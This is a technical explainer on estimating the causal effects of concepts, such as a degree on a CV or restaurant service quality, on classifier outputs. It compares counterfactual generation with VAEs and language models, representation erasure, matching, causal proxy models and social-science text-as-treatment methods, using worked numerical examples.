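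With a classifier, the analyst can easily fix this by taking new CVs from the chosen subgroup, writing counterfactuals for them and running the model again. In the example, the expected effect on the new CVs is zero. Repeating this with one subgroup after another until a result holds up brings back the original problem.

### Estimates from a handful of inputs

Small subgroups produce noisy averages. Partial pooling reduces the noise by combining a subgroup's own average with the overall average:

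pooled estimate = w × subgroup average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across subgroups, σ is the standard deviation of the error in one individual effect, and n is the number of inputs in the subgroup. Suppose τ is 0.05, σ is 0.2 and the overall average effect is zero. A subgroup of four CVs with an average effect of +0.20 gets w = 0.2 and a pooled estimate of +0.04. If the same average came from 100 CVs, w would be 0.86 and the estimate would be +0.17. Matton and colleagues pool their estimates for single questions in a similar way.

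Bi and colleagues note that the assumed distribution of the effects determines how strongly the estimates move towards the average. The formula suits effects that cluster around a common value. In the third CV model, every effect is either −0.2 or +0.2, so pooling moves all the estimates towards zero, which is wrong for every CV. Pooling CVs with a senior title separately from those without one would avoid this, but the analyst has to know that the title matters.

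## Estimating effects by generating counterfactual inputs

The most direct way to estimate a concept effect is to generate counterfactual inputs. A neural network or a human editor makes a version of each input with the concept changed. The analyst then runs the model on both versions and subtracts one score from the other. Each difference estimates an individual effect, and the average of the differences estimates the CaCE. Because the generated inputs don't depend on the model being explained, the analyst can use the same set to compare several models.

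### The error of a generated counterfactual

Take an input x that lacks the concept. Let x(1) be the true counterfactual and x̃(1) the generator's version of it. The true effect is f(x(1)) − f(x), and the estimate is f(x̃(1)) − f(x). The score of the original cancels when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves

error = f(x̃(1)) − f(x(1))

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) define the error of a rewritten text in the same way. Over many inputs, the average error is the difference between the model's mean output on the generated counterfactuals and its mean output on the true ones. When an input already has the concept, the generator has to remove it, and the error counts with a minus sign because the analyst subtracts the model's output on the rewritten text.

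Nobody can compute this error for real inputs, because that requires the true counterfactual, but the formula shows which flaws matter. If the CV model ignores layout, a strange layout in a generated CV adds no error. Averaging over many inputs reduces the error from random flaws but not from systematic ones.

The most damaging systematic flaw is a leak, in which the generator changes another concept along with the intended one. Suppose a generator adds a degree to CVs without one, and the share with a senior title rises by 20 percentage points because degrees and senior titles often appear together in its training text. In the first CV model a senior title adds 0.5 to the score, so the leak adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and moves the estimated effect of the degree from −0.10 to 0. The generator has introduced the same kind of bias that an unrecorded concept causes.

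Gat and colleagues prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, which means they rank concept changes by their true effects. But their definition of an approximate counterfactual requires the error to average zero, and a leak breaks that condition. If mentioning a hobby lowers the score by 0.05 and the generator adds hobbies without a leak, the leaky estimates make the hobby look worse for an applicant than the degree, even though the degree lowers the score twice as much.

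Averaging several generated versions of the same input removes only the random part of the error. Gat and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite restaurant reviews and measured an ICaCE error for BERT of 0.47 with one rewrite per review and 0.42 with ten. If the errors had been random and independent, averaging ten rewrites would have reduced them by about two thirds. Most of the remaining error must therefore have come from errors common to all ten rewrites, or from the human-edited reviews used as the reference.

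An analyst can check whether an edit altered other concepts by labelling those concepts before and after it. Gat and colleagues trained a small classifier for each concept and used it to discard rewrites that had altered a concept they wanted to keep. This method detects changes only in concepts that someone has listed.

### Drawing pairs of images with a variational autoencoder

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) as their generator. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and its decoder reconstructs the image from z. The VAE is conditional because both networks also receive the image's class and concept labels. After training on the same kind of images as the classifier, the decoder can generate any combination of class and concept, such as a green horizontal bar.

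Goyal and colleagues tried two procedures. Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder, which takes a random z and a chosen class and draws two images that differ only in the concept label. The estimate is the difference between the classifier's scores for the two images, averaged over many samples of z. EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image. The encoder turns it into z, and the decoder redraws it with the concept label flipped. The estimate is the difference between the classifier's scores for the real image and the redrawn one. EncDec-CaCE can therefore explain a particular image or a chosen set of images, which Dec-CaCE cannot.

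Both procedures hold the class label fixed. In the bars data, the class is the bar's orientation, and nearly all horizontal bars are red. A decoder that received only the colour could learn to draw a vertical bar whenever the colour was set to green, which would move the estimate closer to ConExp. With orientation as a separate input, the decoder can change the colour without changing the orientation, but it must learn to draw green horizontal bars from very few examples.

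The table compares both estimates with the true effect for the coloured bars and for the bathroom and shower photographs with a pasted object.

| Data | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
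| Scenes | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 |
| | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 |
| | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 |
| | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 |

Dec-CaCE is within about 0.06 of the true effect in every row and ranks the effects correctly in both datasets. EncDec-CaCE is only about half the true effect in most rows where there is an effect. It also ranks the 99/50 scenes above the 95/5 scenes, whose true effect is nearly twice as large.

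Goyal and colleagues note that Dec-CaCE does better on the bars but don't explain why. One possibility is that z still carries the colour of the original bar, so flipping the label only partly recolours it. Another is that the classifier reacts to differences between real and redrawn images, which affect EncDec-CaCE because it compares the two. Decoding the same z twice, once with the original label and once with the flipped one, would help distinguish these explanations. For the 99/1 bars, a difference in classifier output near 0.58 between the two drawings would mean that redrawing was the cause, while a difference near 0.30 would mean that z still carried the colour.

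On the celebrity portraits, the ranking of the two procedures reverses. EncDec-CaCE is within 0.01 of the reference effect of blonde hair in all five rows, while Dec-CaCE is too high by up to 0.09. But the reference for the portraits comes from StarGAN, which, like EncDec-CaCE, redraws a real photograph and compares the result with the original. The two may share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the results for bars and scenes. For the coloured digits, where the reference is exact, both Dec-CaCE and EncDec-CaCE come within 0.005 of it.

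The accuracy of the estimates also depends on the quality of the VAE. On the digits, a VAE with a convolutional encoder, which suits images, gave estimates 8 to 49 per cent closer to the true effect than one with a simpler encoder.

The two diagnostic tests mentioned earlier, in which Goyal and colleagues measured effects of 0.152 for the digit itself and 0.003 for a meaningless label, check whether the generator works at all. Both are needed because a decoder that ignored its concept label would pass the test with the meaningless label but fail the one with the digit. A decoder could pass both tests and still change other concepts along with the intended one, such as by adding bicycles whenever it draws a car, which is the kind of failure Goyal and colleagues worry about.

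They also report the tests only for the digits, the data on which both procedures worked best, so we don't know whether the tests would have exposed the failure of EncDec-CaCE on the bars. The first test is also hard to interpret because they label the 0.152 as a ground-truth effect. If that label is correct, the figure measures the classifier's behavior and can't be used to assess the VAE.

### Telling a language model what to keep

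Text generators no longer need training for each dataset. Gat and colleagues give a large language model a review and ask it to change one concept, for example to turn praise of the food into criticism. The prompt also lists the concepts that the model must keep, and a causal graph determines the list:

- Confounders stay fixed. If titles lead to degrees, a CV that gains a degree should keep its job title.
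- Mediators stay free if the analyst wants the total effect, and fixed if the analyst wants the direct effect. If degrees lead to titles, a CV that gains a degree may also gain a better job.
- Colliders stay free. The star rating of a restaurant depends on the food, the service and everything else. A model that had to make the service rude and keep the rating at four stars could only do so by improving something else in the review.

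Confounders are held fixed here for the same reason as in back-door adjustment. The analyst prompts a model for a text in which the confounders haven't changed, instead of comparing recorded inputs that happen to share them. For the restaurant reviews, this means keeping the other three concepts fixed and never mentioning the rating.

Gat and colleagues illustrate the choice with a patient who writes to a doctor about a severe cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In their graph, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, and coughing can make the throat sore. When they told GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep both other symptoms, it changed only the sentences about the cough. For the total effect, they told it to keep the loss of taste and added that a cough could affect the throat. The sore throat barely changed in one of the two resulting messages and was clearly milder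 in the other.

That variation is appropriate, since a weaker cough doesn't always mean a better throat, but the proportions are hard to get right. If degrees lead to titles in the CVs, earning a degree raises the share of applicants with a senior title by 40 points, and the total effect is +0.10. A language model that is free to change titles, but does so for only 20 applicants in 100, gives an estimate of zero. The 20-point leak gives the same estimate, which is wrong for both the direct effect of −0.10 and the total effect. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that language models may misjudge such probabilities and suggest reweighting the generated texts to match the true ones. But an analyst who knew the true probabilities well enough to do this would already know much of the answer.

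Toker and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on their synthetic job applications. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to do the editing and took the total effect given by their equations as the reference. The table shows averages over three explained models. Error is the ICaCE error, and agreement is the share of comparisons between two concept changes that are ordered correctly, so guessing would score about 0.5.

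| Instruction | Error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Change the concept (nothing else specified) | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Keep all other concepts | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Keep the confounders | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Keep the confounders, and name the mediators as free to change | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Toker and colleagues describe the last prompt as the best and use it in their other experiments. But in their averages, the prompt to keep everything fixed did better on both measures, even though it asks for a direct effect and the reference is a total effect. Gemini was not given the equations, so perhaps its changes to the mediators introduced more error than leaving them alone. The differences are small and come from one dataset, but the table does support the claim that an instruction to keep something fixed is better than none.

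### Rewriting twice

Language models also make unrequested changes. Reber and colleagues, who study reward models (models that score the answers of AI systems during training), found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a text, whatever else it is supposed to change. Suppose a degree changes a CV's score by −0.10, and a typical rewrite also makes the CV tidier, which adds 0.05. Adding a degree then gives an estimated effect of −0.05. Removing one gives −0.15, because the rewritten CV without the degree gets the extra 0.05. With equal numbers of CVs with and without degrees, the average is still −0.10, but either group alone gives the wrong figure.

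Their remedy is to rewrite each text twice. For a CV without a degree, the generator first adds one and then removes it from the new text. The analyst compares the two rewritten texts and leaves the original out. Both are tidy, so the bonus for tidiness cancels and the estimate is −0.10 for either group. Dec-CaCE also compares two generated inputs, and the same cancellation may partly explain its advantage over EncDec-CaCE.

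Reber and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must be the same whether the rewrite adds or removes the concept, and their effect on the score must be additive with the concept's effect. If the generator adds titles along with degrees but leaves them in place when it removes the degrees, both texts contain the extra titles and the estimate is correct. If it removes the titles too, the first assumption fails, the difference includes the titles' effect, and the estimate is zero, as before.

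The second CV model violates the other assumption, because the effect of a degree depends on the title. A generator that gave every applicant a senior title would produce an estimate of −0.10, when the true average is +0.05. Reber and colleagues present their assumptions only as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can yield a correct estimate.

Rewriting twice is a useful check even where the assumptions fail. If a rewrite changed nothing but the concept, changing it back should restore the original scores. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of answers from a dialogue dataset and then changed it back, the distribution of rewards visibly shifted from the original.

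### Editing the representation

Some methods change the model's internal activations instead of generating a new input. *CausaLM* trains a copy of the language model further until the concept can no longer be predicted from its representation, which must still contain chosen confounders, and then compares the predictions of the two versions. LEACE, which Toker and colleagues tested, uses a formula to remove everything about a concept that a linear classifier could detect. Removing gender from a nurse's interview doesn't turn it into an interview with a nurse of the other gender, so Toker and colleagues used LEACE only for symptoms, where the alternative to having one is not having it. Even there, erasure doesn't produce the activations of a text without the symptom, since texts with and without it end up alike. LEACE can also remove part of another concept that helps to predict the erased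 one. Suppose a layer stores a CV's senior title in one unit and the degree in another, and the title helps to predict the degree. For a CV with both, erasing the degree lowers the degree unit from 1 to 0.5 and the title unit from 1 to 0.8. The score drops from 0.70 to 0.65 because part of the title is lost, which wrongly suggests that the degree had helped the applicant, when the model penalises it.

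### What better generators have changed

Goyal and colleagues had to train their 2019 VAE on labelled examples of the classifier's own images, and for the scenes they had to add photographs from a larger collection. Analysts can now prompt a general-purpose model for an edited text or picture in plain words, so they can use the method for concepts that no dataset labels. This also changes the generating process on which the CaCE depends. A VAE trained on street photographs is at least trained to place cars where they appear in those photographs, whereas a general-purpose model places them where they appeared in its own training data.

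Errors have also become harder to see, since a mistake in fluent text is less obvious than a half-recoloured bar. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o turned a hostile film review into an enthusiastic one by calling the film the best instead of the worst, but left in the reviewer's remark that kindness had earned the film a 2 instead of a 1.

The larger advance is that researchers can now compute the error of a generated counterfactual, because datasets such as Toker and colleagues' include the true counterfactual. Language-model edits, which had beaten every practical matching method on the restaurant reviews, did worse than matching on Toker and colleagues' data. Toker and colleagues argue that the edits did well on the reviews because human editors wrote the reference texts, and both people and language models change as little as possible when they edit. An editor can't tell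 from a single job application how much a degree would have changed the applicant's career.

Toker and colleagues' results don't show how well the strongest current models would do. Their study appeared in January 2026 but used Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which both date from 2024. A newer model might more reliably follow instructions to keep a concept fixed, which would reduce leaks, but it would still need information about the applicants to get the mediators right.

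The generator's safety training may also introduce error. Human annotators checked whether GPT-4o's texts conveyed the concept values it had been given. They found 100 per cent of the values in the medical posts and 97.9 per cent in the nurse interviews, but only 84.7 per cent in the job applications. Toker and colleagues suspect that the model filters socially sensitive concepts more heavily. If a generator omits the applicant's new gender from 15 per cent of the texts in which it should change, an effect of −0.10 on the explained model will be estimated at about −0.085.

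## Estimating effects without a generator

Generating a counterfactual for every input can be slow and expensive. Gat and colleagues add that privacy concerns may stop an organisation from sending its texts to an outside language model, which could apply to a company with a file of CVs. The alternative is to estimate effects from existing inputs, using their concept labels and the explained model's outputs. These estimates rely on ignorability and overlap.

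Suppose a classifier predicts 3.8 stars for the toy review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and would predict 4.8 stars for the same review with a friendly waiter. The individual effect of better service is then +1.0. The analyst has to estimate this effect without the second text.

### Switching a label in a regression

The S-learner fits a regression that predicts the model's output from a text's concept labels, then switches one label and measures how the prediction changes. The S stands for "single", because one regression covers every value of the concept. For a new text, Abraham and colleagues predict the labels with separate classifiers.

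The lobster review praises the food and the ambiance, criticises the service and doesn't mention noise. Suppose the regression predicts 3.5 stars for these labels and 4.6 stars when the service label is changed to positive. The estimated effect is +1.1, close to the true +1.0. The regression's prediction for the original review is 0.3 too low, perhaps because "excellent" is stronger praise than usual. This has little effect on the estimate, since the edited review would contain the same word and subtracting one prediction from the other removes the shared error.

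Any other review with the same labels also gets an estimate of +1.1, whether its author found the waiter a little slow or was insulted by him. Four concepts with three values each give 81 combinations of labels, so the S-learner can distinguish at most 81 kinds of review. It also returns estimates for combinations that never occur in the data, without flagging them as extrapolations.

More data of the same kind helps little. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* reports an S-learner error of 0.74 for BERT without counterfactuals and 0.73 with human-edited reviews added to its training data. The regression uses only each review's four labels and score, so it treats an edited review like any other.

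### Finding a text that already exists

Matching keeps the whole text. The analyst starts with a set of candidates that have the new concept value, picks the one most similar to the original and uses it as the counterfactual:

match(x) = the candidate x′ with C = c′ for which s(φ(x), φ(x′)) is largest

estimated effect = f(match(x)) − f(x)

Here φ turns a text into a list of numbers and s measures the similarity of two such lists, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. Matching methods differ mainly in their choice of φ.

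The simplest method, which Abraham and colleagues call Approx, requires the labels to agree exactly. For the lobster review, it picks at random from the reviews that praise the food, ambiance and service and don't mention noise. Gat and colleagues give the example "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." If the classifier predicts 4.5 stars for it, the estimated effect is +0.7. The estimate is 0.3 too low because a different person wrote this review about a different dinner, with milder praise.

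Exact matching fails when no candidate has the right labels. Gat and colleagues had about 730 candidate reviews, an average of nine for each of the 81 combinations, but the reviews were not spread evenly and Approx sometimes found no match. The analyst then knows that the data contain no suitable comparison, which would not be apparent with the S-learner.

Propensity scores, a standard tool in medical statistics, reduce all the confounders to one number, the probability that a unit receives the treatment given its confounders. In the CV example, the probability that an applicant has a degree is 0.7 with a senior title and 0.3 without one, so matching on this score is the same as matching on the title. With several confounders, two texts can have equal scores and still differ in every concept, which is acceptable when estimating an average effect but not an individual one.

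In Gat and colleagues' version, a classifier reads the whole review and estimates the probability that the service is praised. Matching on this probability did slightly worse than choosing a candidate at random, probably because the text reveals how good the service was. The lobster review gets a probability near 0, and nearly all the candidates get one near 1. The closest candidate is therefore the one whose praise of the service is hardest to recognise, even if it has little in common with the lobster review.

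Text embeddings can be used to compare texts without concept labels. A pre-trained network turns each review into a vector, and reviews with similar wording and meaning end up close together. But this similarity reflects everything in the text. For example, the candidate "Terrible lobster and decor, but friendly waiter" shares most of its words with the original and has the right value for service, so an ordinary embedding may well rank it above the pizza review. If the classifier predicts 2.0 stars for it, the estimated effect of better service is −1.8.

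Fine-tuning the embedding network on the classifier's own task can remove the effect being estimated, although it should also help the network ignore irrelevant details. A network trained to predict star ratings tends to put reviews with the same rating close together. Among reviews that praise the service, the nearest to the lobster review would then be those with about 3.8 stars, perhaps because the food was dull, and the estimated effect would be about zero. Telling a generator to keep the rating fixed is the same mistake.

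Gat and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they fine-tuned an embedding network on star ratings, its error rose from 0.45 to 0.59 for the size of the effects on BERT and from 0.60 to 0.79 for their direction. In 2026, however, Toker and colleagues found that matching with representations from a model fine-tuned on the dataset did best overall on their synthetic texts. Those texts are longer and contain more concepts than the restaurant reviews, so a general-purpose embedding may pick up more irrelevant detail.

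### Imperfect matches and the average of several

A poor match adds noise to an estimate and can also bias it. Suppose a matching method finds a CV with the same job title 80 per cent of the time. Under the first CV model, a CV with neither a degree nor a senior title scores 0.3. Its matches with a degree score 0.2 if they have the same title and 0.7 if they don't, for an average of 0.3, so the degree seems to have no effect. For a CV with a senior title and no degree, the same calculation gives an effect of −0.20. Averaged over all the CVs, the estimated effect is −0.06, but the true effect is −0.10 for every CV.

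Gat and colleagues' proof of order-faithfulness covers matches as well as generated texts, but only if their errors average zero, and these don't.

Close matches can have the same problem when a confounder is a quantity. Suppose each year of experience adds 0.01 to the score and degree holders tend to have more experience. The closest match for an applicant with three years of experience and no degree may be a degree holder with five years, which adds 0.02 to the estimated effect of the degree. Other matches will tend to be off in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel. The analyst could estimate the 0.02 by regressing the score on experience, then subtract it.

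Averaging the estimates from the K best matches reduces the noise but worsens the bias, since each further match is less similar to the original. If the matches' random errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the average is

(average systematic error of the K matches)² + σ²/K

Suppose that σ is 0.6 stars and that the systematic error is zero for the best match and grows by 0.012 stars with each rank after it:

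| Matches averaged (K) | Systematic error | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

Gat and colleagues found a similarly shaped curve for their own matching method, which they call the causal model. Its error was lowest at about 20 matches and returned to the single-match level after about 100. The improvement was much smaller than in the invented table. For DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, ten matches lowered the error from 0.66 to 0.56. As with averaged rewrites, part of the remaining error probably comes from the human-edited reference reviews.

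Averaging improved even random matches. Across five explained models and three distance measures, ten randomly chosen reviews with the right value for the target concept had an average error of 0.54, compared with 0.52 for a single review chosen by the causal model. The causal model still did better when it also used ten matches, with an error of 0.46.

If K is large enough to include every candidate, all matching methods estimate the effect as the mean score of the texts with the new concept value minus the score of the original text. Averaging these estimates over the originals gives ConExp, with all its confounding.

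### A similarity measure trained on four kinds of text

Gat and colleagues' causal model uses an embedding from an encoder they trained specifically for matching. For each review and each change of concept, they collected four sets of texts. The table shows their examples for the lobster review when the service becomes positive. The scores are invented.

| Kind of text | Example | Score | Estimated effect |
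|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 4.8 | +1.0 |
| Match | A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service. | 4.5 | +0.7 |
| Misspecified counterfactual | Excellent lobster and rude waiter. | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| Misspecified match | Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food. | 1.3 | −2.5 |

ChatGPT wrote the counterfactuals, up to ten for each change. In a misspecified counterfactual, ChatGPT has edited the wrong concept. Here it removed the decor and left the waiter rude, so the −0.5 measures the loss of the decor, not a change in service. A match is a real review in which the other concepts have the same values as in the original. In a misspecified match, the other concepts differ.

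The training aims to make the encoder rank the four kinds in the order of the table. A misspecified counterfactual comes above a misspecified match because it still shares the original's wording and most of its concepts. For any two kinds, A and B, with A higher in the ranking, the contrastive loss is

L = −ln [Σ_A exp(s_a/τ) / (Σ_A exp(s_a/τ) + Σ_B exp(s_b/τ))]

where s_a and s_b are the cosine similarities between the original and the texts of each kind, and τ, the temperature, is 0.1. The loss is small when the texts of kind A are closer to the original than those of kind B. Suppose there is one text of each kind, and the pizza review has a similarity of 0.7 while a misspecified match has 0.8. The loss is ln(1 + e) = 1.31. If training swaps the two similarities, it falls to 0.31.

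Four kinds of text form six pairs, and the full objective sums six such losses. The printed formula repeats one pair and omits the comparison of matches with misspecified matches. This is evidently a misprint, because the intended ranking needs all six pairs.

Gat and colleagues then left out parts of the training and tested the resulting encoders on three sets of candidates. The first contained only ordinary reviews. The second also included the human-written counterfactuals, and the third also included the misspecified ones. The figures are average errors over five models being explained, with one match per review.

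| Training | Ordinary reviews | With true counterfactuals | With misspecified counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| No counterfactuals | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| No matches | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| No misspecified counterfactuals | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| No misspecified matches | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| No ChatGPT texts of either kind | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT's faulty edits not filtered out | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.77 |

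When the candidates are ordinary reviews, the error is about the same whichever part is missing. The encoder trained without any text from ChatGPT has an error of 0.66, compared with an average of 0.75 for Approx. With ChatGPT's concept labels in place of the human ones, the error is 0.65. An organisation that can't send its texts to a language model could therefore still train such an encoder on its own labelled data.

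The second column shows that the encoder nearly always finds a very good counterfactual if one is available. The error of 0.65 is therefore due mostly to the candidate set, which contains nothing closer than another diner's review.

Gat and colleagues use the third column to argue for the full objective, since the encoders that do best with true counterfactuals do worst in that column. But a misspecified counterfactual still criticises the service, and the method considers only candidates labelled as praising it, so such a text would be a candidate only if it were mislabelled. The third column is therefore mainly relevant to datasets with labelling errors.

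Matching is fast because the encoder only has to compute one vector per new text and compare it with stored ones. Gat and colleagues say that it is up to 1,000 times faster than generating counterfactuals with a language model:

| Method | One review | 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 0.03 s | 0.27 s |
| T5, a small generator fine-tuned on human edits | 0.84 s | 84 s |
| ChatGPT | 2.45 s | 245 s |

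For 100 reviews, the causal model is about 900 times as fast as ChatGPT, or about 1,100 times as fast if each method uses ten texts per review. For a single review, it is about 80 times as fast. ChatGPT took exactly 100 times as long for 100 reviews as for one, so the researchers apparently counted its requests as running one after another, while the encoder processed the reviews together. Sending the requests in parallel would narrow the gap. The timings date from 2023 and exclude training, for which ChatGPT had to write edits for every training review.

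Like generated counterfactuals, the matches can be used to explain any number of classifiers. However, Gat and colleagues train a separate encoder for each concept.

### A second network that predicts the counterfactual output

A causal proxy model predicts the explained model's output on a counterfactual text without needing that text. The proxy, P, is a second network that starts as a copy of the explained model, N. It is trained to match N's output on ordinary texts and, when given a text and a change of concept, to return N's output on an approximate counterfactual of that text.

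*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* describes two versions. The input-based version adds a new marker to the vocabulary for each possible change, such as "service becomes positive", and appends it to the text. Its training objective is

CE(N(x), P(x)) + 3 × CE(N(x̃), P(x; t))

where x is the original text, x̃ the approximate counterfactual, t the marker and CE the cross-entropy, which measures how far P's output is from N's. For the lobster review, P receives the original text plus the marker for better service and learns to return N's output for the version with the friendly waiter. To explain a new text, the analyst appends the marker, runs P and subtracts N's score for the original. The approximate counterfactuals are necessary only during training.

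The hidden-state version changes the network's internal activations instead of its input. The researchers assign each concept a slice of the activations at one point in the network. In BERT, each slice is 192 of the 768 activations at the first position of the text in the tenth of twelve layers, so four concepts use all 768. To simulate better service, they run P on another review that praises the service, copy its service slice into the run on the lobster review, and finish the computation.

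During training, P has to match N's output for the edited lobster review, even though the other review may have bad food or a noisy room. The only information P gets about the change is in the copied slice. If the slice also contained information about food, the other review's food would affect the prediction and increase the loss. The training therefore pushes everything about service, and nothing else, into the service slice. An additional loss trains a small classifier to predict each concept's label from its slice, but this loss contributes little. For BERT, removing it raised the error from 0.45 to 0.47, while removing the slice-copying objective raised the error to 0.79.

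A proxy can reproduce N's scores on ordinary texts and still fail to predict N's counterfactual behaviour, so matching scores don't show that the proxy's effects are accurate. The researchers also used BERT as its own proxy, with no further training, and copied slices between reviews in the same way. This proxy matches BERT perfectly on ordinary texts, but its error was 0.80.

Tracing each word's influence on the prediction through one slice at a time can also show which words the proxy uses for each concept. In a review that complained about loud music and praised friendly waiters and delicious pasta, "loud" had the strongest negative influence through the noise slice, and "friendly" and "waiter" had strong positive influences through the service slice. "Delicious" also had a strong positive influence through the service slice, although it describes the food, so the slices did not fully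 separate the concepts.

### Training a proxy without edited texts

Few organisations have thousands of human-written counterfactuals, so the researchers also trained proxies on pairs of existing reviews. For each original review, they sampled another whose labels differed from it in only one concept. They used each pair in both directions and added some pairs of identical texts, for which the effect should be zero. This produced 74,574 training pairs from 1,755 reviews, compared with 19,684 pairs from the human edits.

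The sampled pairs were much less useful than human edits. The input-based proxy for BERT had an error of 0.63 with sampled pairs and 0.45 with human edits. The best earlier method for BERT, which used no counterfactuals, had an error of 0.74.

The difference makes sense because the choice of a sampled counterfactual for the lobster review depends only on that review's labels. The proxy can at best predict N's average output over all the reviews with the target labels, which is the same for every original with the same labels. A proxy that learned this average perfectly would work like Approx with K set to the number of available matches. A human edit keeps the rest of the original, so the proxy can also learn how N responds to the other details in the text.

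The researchers attribute the proxies' advantage over the S-learner to the counterfactual training objective, because adding the same data to the S-learner made almost no difference. But the S-learner sees only four labels, while the proxy sees the whole text, so the advantage could also come from the richer input. The test without the slice-copying objective is better evidence that the objective matters.

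Gat and colleagues mainly criticise the method for needing a separate proxy for every explained model. A company comparing ten models for screening CVs would have to train ten proxies, and another after each update to a model. The method also needs more access than the other methods here. The researchers initialised each proxy with the explained model's weights, which a company can't do for a model it can only query through a provider. A proxy could start from a different network, but the published results don't show how much accuracy would be lost.

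*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* suggests avoiding the duplication by deploying the proxy in place of the original model. The hidden-state proxies trained on human edits predicted star ratings about as well as the models they copied. The proxy for BERT had an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of 0.69, compared with 0.70 for BERT itself. The proxy for RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, scored 0.71, compared with 0.70 for RoBERTa itself. The proxy for BERT also predicted its own counterfactual outputs with less error (0.38) than it predicted BERT's (0.45). However, replacing the model helps explain only future decisions, so an applicant whom the old model rejected would still need an explanation of that model.

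## Text as the treatment, from social science to language models

Political scientists study the same kind of effect as the CaCE, but in human readers instead of classifiers. For example, they ask whether voters rate a candidate more highly if the candidate's biography mentions military service. The biography is the treatment and the rating is the outcome. As with a degree on a CV, researchers can't add military service to the biography without also changing its wording.

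### Turning texts into treatments

Every biography is unique, so the effect of one whole biography is a poor guide to the effect of another. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) therefore starts from a codebook, a function g that reduces each text to a few values, such as 1 if it mentions military service and 0 if it doesn't. A person, a keyword search or a trained classifier can apply the codebook. Its values serve the same purpose as the concept labels in earlier sections.

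When a codebook covers several properties, Egami and colleagues estimate the average marginal component effect:

AMCE_k = Σ_z E[Y(Z_k = 1, Z_−k = z) − Y(Z_k = 0, Z_−k = z)] · m(z)

Y is the reader's response, Z_k is the property of interest, Z_−k stands for the other coded properties, and m(z) is a set of weights that the analyst must specify. A CaCE also depends on how common the other concepts are, but its weights come from the data-generating process.

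The key assumption, called sufficiency, is that two texts with the same codes get the same response on average. To illustrate how easily this fails, Egami and colleagues describe two biographies that both mention military service, one of which adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. A weaker version allows uncoded features to affect the response as long as they are unrelated to the coded ones.

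### A codebook that depends on the experiment

Researchers rarely know which properties matter before they have read some of the texts, which causes a problem even in a randomised experiment. Egami and colleagues give an example in which text is the outcome. Four people each write a short text after receiving a treatment or not. With the treatment, the first two would write about candidates' morals and the other two about polarisation. Without it, the first two would write about taxes and the other two about immigration. If only the first two receive the treatment, the researcher sees just morals and immigration and writes a codebook with two categories. If only the first and third receive it, all four topics appear and the codebook has four categories. The quantity being estimated therefore depends on who is assigned to treatment, so it makes no sense to ask whether the estimate is right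 on average.

In the published version of the paper, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) call this the fundamental problem of causal inference with latent variables. It also brings a more familiar risk, that a researcher who tries many codebooks on the same texts will eventually find one that shows an effect.

They address both problems by writing the codebook using one part of the data and estimating the effect on the rest, which the researcher may look at only once. In an experiment on attitudes to immigration, Egami and colleagues looked at the second half of the data and found that some of their topic labels were inaccurate. Relabelling would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they recruited another 1,000 respondents and ran the experiment again.

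Egami and colleagues also applied the method to 113,424 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to find which features of a complaint lead to a timely response from the company. They used 10 per cent of the complaints to identify features with the method from *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora* (Fong and Grimmer, 2016), which looks for yes-or-no features that help to predict both the words of a text and the response to it. In the other 90 per cent, detailed complaints and complaints about loan payments were more likely to get a prompt response, and complaints about debt collectors were less likely to. The complaints were not randomly assigned, and Egami and colleagues acknowledge that a complainant's demographic group could influence both the topic and the response.

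### Randomising the readers is not enough

Fong and Grimmer show in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* that confounding can remain even when each reader gets a randomly chosen text. Suppose a company sends each of its recruiters one CV, drawn at random from its files, and the recruiters score CVs exactly as the first CV model does. The recruiters who see a degree resemble those who don't, but the CVs with a degree still list more senior titles, so the difference in mean scores is +0.10, the same misleading value as ConExp.

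Fong and Grimmer call the degree a latent treatment, one that an experimenter can change only by changing the text. They aim to estimate the property's average effect over the texts' unmeasured features, weighted by how common those features are. The difference in mean responses equals this effect if the unmeasured features either don't influence the response or are unrelated to the property. The same conditions rule out omitted-variable bias in a study without randomisation.

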